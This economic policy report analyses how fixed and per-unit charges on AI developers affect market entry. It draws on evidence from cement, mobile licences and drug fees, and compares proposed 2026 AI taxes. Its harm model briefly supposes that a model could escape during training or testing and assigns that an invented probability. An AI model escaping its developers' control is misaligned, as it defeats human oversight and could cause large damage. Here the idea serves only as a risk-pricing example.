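In several industries, the number of firms or factories fell after a fixed charge took effect, but it is hard to tell how much of the fall the charge caused. The best evidence comes from American cement, where new rules in 1990 made plants more expensive to open without making cement more expensive to produce. Economists have also used that industry to simulate a per-unit charge. European mobile phone licences and the fees on American generic drug makers look more like fixed levies than the cement rules do, but their effects are harder to separate from those of other events.

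### The cost of opening a cement plant

Cement is a good match for the example market. One producer's cement is much like another's, and a few firms in each region choose how much to sell. Shipping is so expensive that most cement stays within 200 miles of the plant, and the median American market has four firms.

The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required every large plant to get an operating permit. A new cement plant also had to go through separate environmental testing and certification. *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan 2012) cites industry estimates that the testing and certification added $5 million to $10 million to the cost of building a plant. The government took another twelve years to settle the emission limits, so producing a ton of cement cost about the same as before. The rules were therefore close to a tax on entry, except that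 firms paid the money to engineers instead of the government.

Nobody records the full cost of entering the cement market, so Ryan inferred it from what firms did. Ryan first used plant records for 1980 to 1998 to estimate demand, production costs, and how often firms entered, expanded or closed, given their own capacity and their rivals'. Ryan then simulated the profits of a firm that behaved this way and of one that behaved slightly differently. If firms choose the most profitable option, the costs of expanding and closing must make their actual choices more profitable than the alternatives.

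The last step was to estimate the entry cost from how often firms entered. If a new plant could expect to earn $100 million after paying for its equipment, but firms hardly ever entered, then most firms must have faced an entry cost of more than $100 million.

Ryan found that the average sunk cost of entry rose by 22% after 1990, from about $183 million to $223 million, excluding the cost of the plant's capacity. The chance that a potential entrant could enter for less than $50 million fell from 9.6% to 3.8%. The cost of expanding an existing plant hardly changed.

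Fifteen cement plants opened in the years before 1990 and only four afterwards. Weak demand probably doesn't explain the decline, because cement prices fell by more than a third during the 1980s and were fairly steady in the 1990s. Closures also dropped, from 51 to six. Some of that drop probably reflects the end of the 1980s slump, but a firm that expects fewer new rivals also has more reason to keep its plant open.

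To find out how the higher entry costs affected competition, Ryan simulated a typical market over 200 years, once with the old entry costs and once with the new ones. He made this comparison for a market that started with two established firms and room for two more, and for one that started with no firms.

| | Two established firms | New market |
|---|---|---|
| Years with four firms, old entry costs | 132 | 136 |
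| Years with four firms, new entry costs | 78 | 84 |
| Change in price per ton | +$1.44 | +$1.47 |
| Change in firms' average profit | +4% | −25% |
| Loss to customers | $63 million | $66 million |
| Total loss | $30 million | $120 million |

Firms already in the market gained from the rules. The largest earned about $33 million more, or 6%, because it faced fewer newcomers. Profits fell in the new market, where every firm had to pay the higher entry cost.

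The average number of firms in these simulations fell from about 3.6 to 3.3. The formula for the example market predicts a similar drop of 0.2 to 0.4 firms, depending on whether the fixed cost includes the plant's capacity.

Ryan estimates a total loss of at least $810 million across the country's 27 markets. The upper estimate of $3.2 billion would apply only if the whole industry had to start again from nothing. Neither figure includes the benefits of cleaner air.

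The Environmental Protection Agency expected certification to cost each plant no more than $5 million. A study that counted only compliance costs would have found a small loss for every cement firm and none for customers. In Ryan's simulation, customers bear most of the loss, and a large established firm gains overall unless its own permit costs more than $33 million.

The effect may be smaller than estimated. The estimated rise in entry costs, about $40 million, is at least four times what the industry thought certification would cost. Ryan's method counts anything that made firms less willing to enter after 1990 as an entry cost, so the estimate may include things unrelated to the rules. Imports, for example, nearly doubled between 1990 and 1998, and some firms imported cement instead of building plants.

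Technology was changing too. *Technology and Market Power* (Miller, Osborne and colleagues, 2023) traces the industry's growing concentration between 1974 and 2019 to a new type of kiln. The kiln used less fuel but required a large investment, and many plants closed as it spread, according to Network Law Review's *Rising Market Power*. Profit margins grew, but prices did not rise.

The same thing can happen in the example market. If a new technology raises the fixed cost from 350 to 500 and cuts the marginal cost from 40 to 30, the market can support four developers instead of five. The price still falls from 60 to 56, and the margin rises from 20 to 26. A fall in the number of firms after a tax may therefore have nothing to do with the tax, especially in an industry like AI, where the cost of building a product is rising quickly anyway.

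### A carbon price on the same industry

*Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2013) uses an extended version of the cement model to study a charge on each ton of carbon dioxide. Producing a ton of cement releases roughly a ton of the gas, so the charge works much like a per-unit tax. A carbon price of $30 per ton would add about $30 to the marginal cost of a ton of cement, which is about $39.

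That is a heavy tax. In the example market, a tax that raised marginal cost by three quarters, from 40 to 70, would reduce the number of developers from five to three.

The simulated effect depends on how long firms have to adjust. If plants can't change their capacity, a carbon price below $15 has almost no effect on the price of cement. Many plants are already producing as much as they can and selling it for well above cost, so they keep producing the same amount and pay the tax out of their profits. When owners can shrink or close plants, some do, and cement becomes more expensive even at a low carbon price.

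AI developers that are short of chips are in a similar position. Suppose each of the five developers in the example market has only enough chips to supply 16 units. The price is then 80, and a per-unit tax of up to 24 doesn't change it. The developers bear the whole tax, as they would a levy, until they can change how many chips they order. The earlier result that customers pay most of a per-unit tax therefore assumes that developers have spare capacity.

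Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?* summarizes the final version of the study, published in 2016. If each ton of carbon dioxide does $30 of harm and firms pay the full $30, the country loses $18 billion overall, even after counting the reduction in emissions. One reason is that firms with market power already sell too little, and the tax makes them sell even less. Another is that imports replace some of the lost production and cause emissions abroad.

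The best tax is therefore well below the harm. When the harm is $45 per ton, the best tax is $15 for inland markets and only $5 for coastal markets, where imports are a bigger threat.

One alternative in the study shows how much a fixed payment can matter. Firms still need a permit for every ton they emit, but they receive some permits free each year and lose them if they close or reduce their capacity. Emitting one more ton costs a firm just as much as under the tax, but the free permits act as a fixed subsidy, the opposite of a fixed levy, so more firms stay open to keep them.

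The 1990 rules raised costs for newcomers and left established firms better off, while the carbon price cuts established firms' profits and drives some of them out of the market. The carbon price also has a much larger effect on output. But it costs firms much more than the certification requirement does, so this comparison doesn't show that per-unit taxes are worse for entry than fixed ones.

The simulation may also exaggerate how much firms would suffer. Miller, Osborne and Sheu (2017), in *Pass-through in a concentrated industry*, examined 30 years of actual cement prices and found that prices rose by more than fuel costs did. They estimate that producers would bear only about 11% of the burden of carbon regulation. In the example market, five developers bear about a third of a small per-unit tax. However, fuel is only part of the cost of cement, so past changes in fuel prices may be a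 poor guide to the effects of a tax that nearly doubles marginal cost.

### Licences for mobile networks

European governments awarded licences for third-generation (3G) mobile networks around 2000, many of them by auction. The winners owed large sums before they had built a network or signed up a customer. Klemperer (2001), who advised the British government on its auction, found that revenue ranged from €20 per inhabitant in Switzerland to €650 in the United Kingdom, although the licences were worth about the same. Much of the difference was due to poorly designed auctions, some of which discouraged newcomers or made it easy for bidders to collude.

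When European governments licensed 3G mobile networks, they generally planned for one more operator than the market already had. *3G mobile telecommunications licenses in Europe*, a statistical study of 17 countries, found evidence that the license fees were too high for that many operators to recover. The 3G markets ended up more concentrated than the second-generation ones.

Germany sold six 3G mobile licences in 2000 for about €8.4 billion each. Two of the winners, MobilCom and Quam, never launched a 3G service, and a merger in 2014 reduced the other four to three. But in the United Kingdom, where the fees were also very high, all five winners launched, and the first merger didn't come until 2010.

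*Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Market for Mobile Telecommunications* (Gruber, 2002) gives a theoretical reason to think the fees limited the number of firms. In its model, as in the example market, fewer firms can cover their costs when the fee is higher.

Bauer (2002) sets out the opposing argument that the fee is a sunk cost and doesn't affect the market afterwards. An operator that has paid billions for a licence can't get the money back by raising its prices, because if a higher price were more profitable, it would have charged that price anyway.

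To see what this argument implies for exit, suppose five developers in the example market have to buy licences before they train their models. They optimistically expect the price to be 170 minus total output, rather than 160 minus total output. Each then expects to earn 469 before its training cost of 350, so it would pay up to 119 for a licence.

If demand turns out to be at its usual level, each developer earns 400. Each has lost money overall but gains 50 by training, so all five stay. If demand is weaker, at 150 minus total output, five developers would earn 336 each, too little to cover the cost of training. One of them abandons its licence, and would have done so even if the licence had been free.

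Gruber (2004), in *Is spectrum still a constraint for mobile telecommunications?*, points out that some winners of mobile licences failed to launch a service, even in countries that gave the licences away. In Sweden, where licences cost almost nothing, Orange won one and then withdrew. The fall in expected profits after 2000 could explain these cases even if the fees had no effect.

The fees could still have done some damage. Operators borrowed heavily to pay them, and a company deep in debt may struggle to raise money for a network worth building. A government might also be more willing to approve a merger between struggling operators. Neither effect appears in the example, where developers can always pay for a profitable investment.

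High fees may have been a result of concentration as well as a cause. *The European UMTS/IMT-2000 license auctions* treats the expected number of competitors as one of the main things that determine what a licence is worth. A bidder will offer more if it expects few rivals or weak competition. Gruber likewise suggests that a high fee may be a sign of future collusion.

A tax on AI developers would differ from these licences. The operators chose their bids, and in return the government protected them by limiting the number of networks. Developers would have no say in the amount of a fixed levy and would get no such protection.

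### Fees on generic drug makers

Generic drugs are cheaper versions of medicines that are no longer under patent. Since October 2012, their manufacturers have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States. The fees came to about $300 million a year, according to *The Generic Drug User Fee Amendments* (Berndt, Conti and Murphy, 2017). A company paid a fee for each application to sell a drug and an annual fee for each factory. Neither fee depended on how much the company sold.

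The fee structure was hard on small companies. *Economic Impacts of the Generic Drug User Fee Act Fee Structure* notes that small firms and first-time applicants were not exempt. A company owed the annual factory fee from the time it applied for approval, so a newcomer had to pay before it could sell anything. The ten largest companies held nearly half of all approvals but paid only about 14% of the factory fees. By those figures, the other companies paid about six times as much in factory fees per approval.

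Berndt and colleagues argue that the fees created a barrier to entry and gave large companies an advantage. Between 2013 and 2017, the number of factories making active ingredients and the number making finished drugs each fell by 10% to 11%.

The fall is not good evidence that the fees drove companies out of the market. The FDA began collecting these factory records to charge the fees, so there is no earlier trend for comparison. A company could also avoid a factory fee by moving production into fewer factories, much as an AI developer could combine training runs to avoid a charge on each one.

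Applications didn't collapse either. The FDA received 1,103 in the year before the fees began, 968 in the first year and more than 1,400 in the second. The number then fell to 539 and later recovered to about 850. Patents on many popular drugs were expiring at the time, which would have encouraged applications regardless of the fees.

Companies also benefited from the fees they paid. The FDA used the money to hire about 1,200 people by 2015, and by the end of that year it had made an initial decision on 84% of its backlog of 2,866 applications. A company that can start selling a drug a year earlier might gain far more than it pays in fees. A tax on AI developers would not have this benefit unless the money paid for something they needed, such as a faster safety review.

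The drug fees also show a problem with dividing a revenue target among the companies that have to pay. Fewer factories registered in the first year than the FDA had expected. As a result, the fee for an American factory making finished drugs was about 17% higher than forecast, according to Pink Sheet's *GDUFA Facility Fees Will Be Significantly Higher Than Expected*.

In the example market, a revenue target can drive out more developers than a fixed levy. Suppose the government wants to raise 1,000 by charging five developers 200 each. They can't all afford that, so one leaves. The other four could stay if the levy remained at 200, but to still raise 1,000, the government has to charge them 250 each. They can't all afford that either, so another leaves, and the remaining three pay about 333 each.

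Small companies soon asked for changes. In 2015, a chemical manufacturers' association called the factory fees an unintended barrier to entry, according to RAPS, an organization for people who work in regulation. In 2017, Congress added an annual fee based on how many approved drugs a company has and ended factory fees for newcomers still waiting for their first approval.

For 2026, the annual fee is about $192,000 for a small company, $767,000 for a medium one and $1.9 million for a large one, according to the FDA's *Generic Drug User Fee Amendments*. Companies of every size pay the same fees of about $239,000 for an American factory making finished drugs and about $358,000 for each application.

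Small companies can therefore still pay much more for each drug. A small company with five approved drugs and one factory owes about $431,000 a year, or $86,000 per drug. A large company with 500 drugs and ten factories owes about $4.3 million, or less than $9,000 per drug.

Critics say the 2017 changes did not go far enough. They calculate, according to RAPS, that fees based on company size bring in only about 35% of the money, and that most of the rest comes from flat fees. The number of manufacturers has been falling, but this could have causes other than the fees, such as low drug prices.

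### Which lessons apply to AI?

Established firms can benefit from a charge that newcomers have to pay, as the theory predicts, and the cement study provides the best evidence for this. The evidence on drug fees confirms that a flat charge costs small companies more per product, but not that it forces them to close. The evidence on mobile licences is consistent with the view that a fee already paid doesn't cause a firm to leave the market, as long as the firm can still raise money.

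None of these cases tests whether a fixed levy removes more firms than a per-unit tax that raises the same revenue. The two cement studies come closest because they cover the same industry with similar models. But the 1990 rules raised no revenue, and the carbon price was a much larger charge.

The cases also provide little evidence of the sudden jumps in the example market. In Ryan's model, entry costs vary at random from one potential entrant to another, so a small charge makes a fourth firm slightly less likely to enter, and there is no threshold above which entry suddenly stops. This model probably suits AI better than the example market does, because developers' costs and prospects differ and outsiders know little about them.

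The most obvious difference between AI and cement is growth. Ryan assumes demand stays the same, which is reasonable for a market that grew by about 2% a year. In the example market, a levy of 50 means demand must grow an extra 14% before a sixth developer can enter. At the growth rate of American cement, that would take about six years. In a market that doubled every year, it would take a little over two months. The delay could be even shorter relative to the life of the industry if training costs kept rising while the levy stayed the same.

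Established cement firms largely avoided the higher entry cost because they had already built their plants, and cement kilns can run for decades. AI models go out of date much faster, so established developers would soon have to pay a levy on each new model too.

Many AI developers also rely on investors to cover their losses, whereas firms in the cement model enter only if they expect future profits to justify the cost. Whether a developer can afford a levy may therefore depend more on investors' confidence than on current sales. Even a large levy might not deter a well-known newcomer while money is easy to raise, but a much smaller one could if investors became more cautious, as they did in telecommunications after 2000.

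Foreign competition may matter more in AI than in any of these industries. Imported cement is expensive to move inland, and a mobile operator needs a licence in the country where its customers live. A foreign AI developer can serve customers over the internet without either obstacle.

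## What would charges enacted or proposed by 2026 do to entry?

Most of the charges proposed in 2026 rise with sales, so they would take a similar share of revenue from a newcomer and a large developer. Flat amounts per token, per developer or per training run would burden the newcomer far more. New York's assessment, which is already law, is probably too small to keep anyone out of the market.

The estimates below compare what two hypothetical companies, an incumbent and an entrant, would owe under each charge. The incumbent has annual revenue of $60 billion and spends $36 billion a year on compute, slightly below Anthropic's pace in the third quarter of 2026. It trains two frontier models a year and sells tokens at an average of $10 per million. The entrant has annual revenue of $600 million, spends $800 million a year on compute, trains one frontier model a year and sells tokens at $1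 per million. The estimates assume that each company's prices and sales stay the same, so they don't show how much of the charges it could recover from customers.

### New York's assessment

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. From January 1, 2027, frontier developers with revenue above $500 million must pay for the office that oversees them. If a developer doesn't pay on time, the office can fine it an amount equal to what it owes, under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

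The law sets neither a rate nor a budget, and it doesn't specify whether the developers' "pro rata shares" are equal or depend on size. The office belongs to the state's Department of Financial Services, whose rules for charging other industries are reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department*. Insurers pay "pro rata" in proportion to the premiums they collected in New York the year before. Banks and cryptocurrency companies pay in whatever proportions the head of the department considers "just and reasonable". The insurance rule suggests that AI developers will pay by size, but the office can write its own rules and could decide otherwise.

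Suppose the office costs $20 million a year and ten developers have to pay for it. Equal shares would be $2 million each, which is 0.33% of the entrant's revenue and 0.003% of the incumbent's. Shares proportional to revenue would be much smaller for both companies, because the law counts affiliates' revenue and some likely payers belong to very large companies such as Google. If the ten developers and their affiliates had combined revenue of $2 trillion, the incumbent would owe $600,000 and the entrant $6,000.

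Equal shares would cost the entrant a hundred times as much as the incumbent, relative to revenue. But $2 million is 0.25% of what the entrant spends on compute, so it is unlikely to deter an investor. The law's other duties may well cost more. A large developer has to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours and normally send the office a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months. Much of that work is a fixed cost too. Loring warned in January that the act could have unintended consequences for emerging companies as well as large ones.

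The burden would be heavier if other states copied the law. Bradford Newman, a lawyer at Eversheds Sutherland, says in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that a competitive AI industry is impossible with 50 states regulating in 50 different ways. He was talking about rules, but the point also applies to fees. Fifty equal-share assessments of $2 million would total $100 million a year, a sixth of the entrant's revenue and 0.17% of the incumbent's. Newman also thinks a federal challenge to the New York law is almost certain.

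### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Representative Greg Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* on August 6, 2026, and the House sent it to two committees (U.S. Congress, 2026). When unemployment is 5% or less, a company would pay 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is higher. These rates would rise with unemployment, as Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. Casar told the New York Times that the revenue-based charge is there to stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token (TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax* reprints the exchange).

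Because the rates differ, a company would owe more under the token measure only if its tokens were worth more than 1.5 times its AI revenue. A company that sells all its tokens at market prices would therefore pay 3% of revenue. The incumbent would owe $1.8 billion and the entrant $18 million.

In the example market, a 3% revenue tax would cut each developer's profit from 50 to 30, and all five would stay. A rate above about 7.5% would make one leave. The bill's rate could reach that level in a recession, when developers might also have fewer customers.

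The tax could be heavier for a newcomer that gives its service away to attract users. The office of Rep. Greg Casar describes the token measure as the value of the tokens a company sells. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, an unofficial summary, describes it as the market value of the tokens a company processes, which would seem to include tokens for free users. Suppose two thirds of the entrant's tokens go to free users, so that it processes tokens worth $1.8 billion but earns $600 million. Under PRIA's version, it would owe $36 million, or 6% of its revenue. A large company with the same proportion of free users would also pay 6%, but it could more easily start charging them.

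For open-weight models, the bill instead taxes the company that deploys the model, and only if that company uses it to reduce its workforce costs. A newcomer that released its model's weights would owe nothing when other companies ran the model themselves, but it would also earn nothing from them. A company like Cursor, which builds its product on an open-weight model, might avoid the tax if it didn't replace its own staff. However, PRIA lists companies that modify models or sell access to them among the taxpayers, so the exemption may be narrower than it appears.

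Untaxed open-weight models would also limit how much other developers could raise prices to cover the tax. The rule could be hard to enforce, because a company that stops hiring may have replaced workers with AI or just had a bad year.

Casar argues for taxing AI directly mainly because the tax would raise more money for jobs as AI use and layoffs grew (Casar (2026), in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*). Casar adds that the tax would work even before AI companies made a profit, but that is a drawback for entry. The entrant spends more on compute than it earns, so it would owe nothing under a tax on profits but $18 million under this bill. When the Times pointed out that many economists also prefer taxing profits to taxing something businesses use, Casar replied that profits might have little to do with AI.

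Senator Mike Rounds argues in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) that taxing AI would slow American development and send it abroad. Casar rejects this as a race to the bottom with China. He sees slower adoption by large companies as partly a benefit because workers would have more time to adjust.

The May version of Casar's plan would have been harder on newcomers because it measured the compute that companies use to train models as well as the tokens they sell. It also proposed a higher rate for AI that big corporations use, which could have helped a developer whose customers were mostly individuals. Neither feature appears in the descriptions of the August bill.

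Casar's office says the tax is for "big AI companies". If Congress wrote a high enough threshold into the law, the entrant would owe nothing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a similar tax of 3% on revenue from model use, according to Osmonbekov, and says it would be against his own economic interest.

### Fifty cents per million tokens

Mark Cuban's proposed tax would also rise with sales, but it would be a flat amount per token, so it would be a larger share of the price for developers that charge less. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, instead proposes a 10% surcharge on token charges (*Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*). The table compares the two, using the upper limit of Cuban's tax, 50 cents.

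| Price per million tokens | Cuban's tax as a share of the price | Weinberg's surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| $50 (output from Claude Fable 5.1) | 1% | 10% |
| $10 (output from Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 5% | 10% |
| $5 | 10% | 10% |
| $1 | 50% | 10% |
| $0.40 (output from GPT-5 nano at its launch in 2025) | 125% | 10% |
| $0.05 (input to GPT-5 nano at its launch in 2025) | 1,000% | 10% |

Cuban's tax would cost the incumbent $3 billion, or 5% of its revenue, and the entrant $300 million, or half of its revenue. If both passed the whole tax on to customers, the incumbent's price would rise from $10 to $10.50 and the entrant's from $1 to $1.50. The entrant would still be much cheaper, but customers who chose it for routine work might decide some of that work was no longer worth paying for.

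Digital Today reports that Cuban's main aim is to save energy by encouraging companies to use fewer tokens. But small, cheap models generally use much less energy per token than large ones, so a flat tax per token could fall hardest on the models that strain the power grid least.

Cuban expects the tax to raise about $10 billion a year at first, which would require taxing at least 20 quadrillion tokens a year. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, objects that companies already have enough reason to be efficient and that the tax would make foreign models more attractive. A foreign rival selling tokens at $1 would gain a large advantage if only American companies paid the tax, but foreign developers would gain none if the government could collect it from every provider selling to Americans.

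Cuban would exempt open-source models, so a newcomer with an open model might pay nothing. The tax would be hardest on a newcomer with a cheap proprietary model.

Weinberg's surcharge avoids this problem because it takes the same share, 10%, of every price. The entrant would owe $60 million and the incumbent $6 billion. Weinberg chose that rate to roughly match what employers pay in payroll taxes, and wants the government to put the money in a fund that Congress could spend only on displaced workers.

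But 10% is a heavy tax in a market with thin profits. In the example market, each of five developers would earn about 340 after the surcharge, less than the fixed cost of 350, so one would leave. The surcharge is fairer to the entrant than Cuban's tax, but the entrant isn't necessarily more likely to survive it. Weinberg expects the leading AI companies to collect the surcharge. If smaller developers didn't have to collect it, the entrant's customers would avoid a 10% charge that the incumbent's customers paid.

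### Half of a company's shares

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would have the government take half of the shares in large AI companies. He puts their value at $7 trillion, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). He describes AI as a public resource built on humanity's collective knowledge and says the public should share its wealth. The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress (Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026)).

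A one-time tax that took shares only from existing companies need not deter entry, because newcomers wouldn't owe it. Existing developers would also still have reason to keep developing models. Suppose a developer in the example market can spend 350 from its own funds on a model that will earn 400. If the government owns half the company, it bears half the cost and receives half the earnings. The private owners bear the other 175 and receive 200, so they still gain.

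Investors might not believe that the government would do this only once, though. Take a newcomer that spends 350 on training and has an even chance of earning 900 or nothing, for an average of 450. If investors think there is a chance s that the government will take half of the company once it succeeds, they expect to keep

450 × (1 − s/2).

That covers the 350 only if s is at most 44%. A government that has taken half of an industry once may struggle to persuade investors that the chance is that low.

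The Sanders bill would explicitly apply to newcomers as well as existing companies. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Congress) would tax any company whose AI receipts exceed $200 million in any year after 2025. Each company would owe the tax only once, but a newcomer that succeeded would have to hand over half of its shares when it crossed that line, so the tax would work as a 50% charge on success. With an even chance of success, its investors would expect to keep 225 after spending 350, so they wouldn't invest. They would need to earn at least 1,400 from a success, instead of 700 without the tax.

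The bill also taxes any shares a company issues later. Suppose the entrant is worth $6 billion, the government already owns half of it, and it raises $1 billion by selling new shares to private investors. It would have to give the government an equal number of new shares for free. The company would then be worth $7 billion, and the government's half would have grown from $3 billion to $3.5 billion. Half of the investors' $1 billion would in effect have gone to the government.

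The bill would treat the two companies most differently here. The incumbent can pay for new models out of its sales, and the government shares that cost. The entrant depends on investors, who would pay the whole cost of a new model and receive half of what it earned. They would back a model costing 350 only if it could earn 700. The entrant could borrow instead, but lenders tend to be wary of companies that lose money. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes that the rule also covers shares issued to employees, which young technology companies often use in place of higher salaries.

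The bill counts a company's gross receipts rather than its profits, a choice that Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) calls "savvy". The tax would therefore reach companies that sell a lot but lose money, as many AI companies do. It also covers data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics, so some of the entrant's suppliers would owe it too.

The effect on competition between existing companies is less clear. A public commission would vote the government's shares with "fair competition" as one of its goals, and the bill forbids it to use the shares to coordinate rivals. But the government would own half of every large rival and would gain little when one took customers from another, so the commission might not press any of them to cut prices.

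### Charges on computing

Representative Andrea Salinas's bill would tax data centre electricity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Leddy reports that Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which corresponds to about 20 gigawatts of continuous use. Based on Epoch AI's figures, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year if construction costs are spread over five years. The tax would add $88 million a year, raising the cost of compute by about 1%.

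If data centres passed on the whole tax, the incumbent would pay about $370 million, or 0.6% of its revenue, and the entrant about $8 million, or 1.4%. The entrant's share is higher because it uses more compute for each dollar of sales. Virginia already charges a slightly higher tax, 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, but developers can avoid it by using data centres in other states.

Senator Mark Kelly's idea of a charge on computational processing would probably divide the burden the same way if it covered both training and inference. At 1% of compute spending, it would cost the two companies almost the same as the Salinas tax.

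Senator Ron Wyden's proposed tax on the gross receipts of data centre operators could favour large developers more. At an assumed rate of 2%, it would cost the entrant $16 million, or 2.7% of its revenue, if the entrant rented all its compute and operators passed on the full tax. A developer that owned its data centres might have no rental receipts to tax, but whether it owed any tax would depend on how the law valued the computing it supplied to itself.

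Tradable compute permits are harder to assess because their price would depend on how many the regulator issued. If the regulator auctioned them, a newcomer would pay the same price per permit as everyone else. If it gave them to developers based on their past compute use, the newcomer would have to buy permits from its rivals, who might not want to sell.

Under the World Economic Forum article's proposal for such permits, developers with stronger safeguards would also need fewer of them. Suppose a developer with an experienced safety team needs 80 permits for a run, while a newcomer without such a team needs 120, or 50% more. The difference may be justified if the newcomer's model is more dangerous. But if the newcomer only lacks the money to have its safeguards evaluated, the rule would act partly as a fixed cost of entry.

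### A charge for each frontier run

A hypothetical flat charge of $100 million on each training run above 10^26 operations would more than double the cost of the smallest runs it covered, but add only a tenth to the cost of a $1 billion run. The first figure assumes that a chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, so that a run just above the threshold takes about 28 million chip-hours and costs roughly $83 million before the charge. No American lawmaker appears to have proposed a large flat charge per training run.

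The entrant would owe $100 million for its one run, or 17% of its revenue. The incumbent would owe $200 million for two runs, or 0.33% of its revenue. If each company keeps 50 cents of every dollar of sales after the cost of serving customers, the entrant would need to increase its sales by $200 million, or a third, to cover the charge. The incumbent would need to increase its sales by 0.7%.

A revenue tax of about 0.5% would collect the same $300 million from the two companies, but the entrant would pay $3 million instead of $100 million.

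### How the charges compare

The table ranks the charges by how much larger a share of revenue they take from the entrant than from the incumbent. A charge can rank high without being large enough to stop the entrant. New York's assessment ranks first if the state divides it equally, but it is one of the smallest charges in the table. The per-run charge and Cuban's tax at its full 50 cents are the most likely to keep the entrant out, because they combine a high ratio with a large bill. The Sanders tax ranks last only because it takes stock instead of money, so a ratio based on revenue doesn't apply.

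| Charge | Status | Incumbent owes (share of revenue) | Entrant owes (share of revenue) | Entrant's share compared with incumbent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York assessment, equal shares | Law, from January 2027 | $2 million (0.003%) | $2 million (0.33%) | 100 times |
| $100 million per frontier run | Hypothetical | $200 million (0.33%) | $100 million (17%) | 50 times |
| Cuban's tax at 50 cents per million tokens | Proposal | $3 billion (5%) | $300 million (50%) | 10 times |
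| Salinas's electricity tax | Bill | $370 million (0.6%) | $8 million (1.4%) | About 2 times |
| Casar's tax, if it counts free tokens and only the entrant has many | Bill | $1.8 billion (3%) | $36 million (6%) | 2 times |
| Casar's tax on AI revenue | Bill | $1.8 billion (3%) | $18 million (3%) | Equal |
| Weinberg's 10% surcharge | Proposal | $6 billion (10%) | $60 million (10%) | Equal |
| New York assessment, shares by revenue | Law, from January 2027 | $600,000 (0.001%) | $6,000 (0.001%) | Equal |
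| Sanders's stock tax | Bill | Half of its shares | Half of its shares, and as many again as it later issues | Equal at first, then heavier for the entrant |

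## Which charge corrects the risk when the number of developers matters?

A regulator needs a fixed charge if each extra developer or training run adds a danger of its own, and a per-unit tax if the danger comes from people using the models. Both kinds of danger probably exist, so a single charge is unlikely to be enough. The right mix also depends on how many developers the market would have without these charges, and on whether fewer developers would be safer, which is disputed.

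### Matching the charge to the harm

Suppose that the expected harm from AI in a year, meaning the damage multiplied by its probability, is

H = h₁N + h₂R + h₃Q

where N is the number of developers, R is the number of training runs and Q is total use.

Theft is an example of harm per developer, because each developer keeps a powerful model on its servers and thieves need to break into only one developer's servers. Loss of control is an example of harm per run, because a new model could escape during training or testing. Misuse by customers, such as fraud or cyberattacks, grows with use.

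These three rates are invented, because nobody has measured them. Each developer has a 0.05% chance each year of a theft that leads to $100 billion of damage, so h₁ is $50 million. Each frontier run has a 0.02% chance of an escape that also leads to $100 billion of damage, so h₂ is $20 million. Misuse does 10 cents of damage per million tokens.

The table applies these rates to the same incumbent and entrant used in the comparison of enacted and proposed charges. The incumbent sells 6 quadrillion tokens a year and trains two frontier models. The entrant sells 600 trillion tokens and trains one.

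| Expected harm from | Incumbent | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Being a developer | $50 million | $50 million |
| Training runs | $40 million | $20 million |
| Use | $600 million | $60 million |
| Total (share of revenue) | $690 million (1.2%) | $130 million (22%) |

If each company paid for the harm it causes, the entrant would owe a far larger share of its revenue than an incumbent would. A charge can therefore be hard on newcomers without being badly designed, since it may reflect that a small developer can lose a dangerous model as easily as a large one.

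A token tax could collect the same $820 million at about 12.4 cents per million tokens. But the entrant would then pay only about $75 million, and neither company would pay anything more for starting another run. The total would be right, while the decisions to enter the market and to train another model would still look cheaper to the developer than they are to everyone else. To correct all three decisions, the government has to charge for each one separately: a levy of h₁ on each developer, a charge of h₂ on each run and a tax of h₃ on each unit of use. (If larger runs are more dangerous, a charge per FLOP fits better than a flat one.)

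Adding the developers' individual risks together works only if the chance of catastrophe is small. If each developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that can happen only once, the fifth developer adds 0.96 percentage points to the overall chance, almost as much as the first. If each has a 20% chance, the fifth adds only about 8 points, because one of the other four would probably have caused the catastrophe anyway.

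### Can one tax be enough?

Carlton and Loury (1980), in *The Limitations of Pigouvian Taxes as a Long-Run Remedy for Externalities*, proved that a per-unit tax generally can't correct a harm that depends on both the number of firms and the size of each. Their example is a steel furnace that pollutes when it starts up, no matter how much steel it then makes. A training run is a close parallel if it is dangerous no matter how many customers the model later attracts.

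In a market of many small, identical firms that can't influence the price, a per-unit tax can give each firm the right incentive to cut output while the number of firms is fixed. Once firms can enter and leave, the tax also has to produce the right number of firms, and one tax rate can't generally do both. The tax doesn't change the efficient scale, so firms stay the same size even if fewer, larger firms would do less harm.

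Their solution is to add a levy equal to

L = (harm added by one more firm) − tq

where tq is the per-unit tax that the firm already pays. Suppose a developer sells 20 units and does harm of 100 by existing and 10 with each unit. It adds 300 of harm, and a tax of 10 per unit collects 200, so the levy should be 100. That is exactly the harm the developer does by existing.

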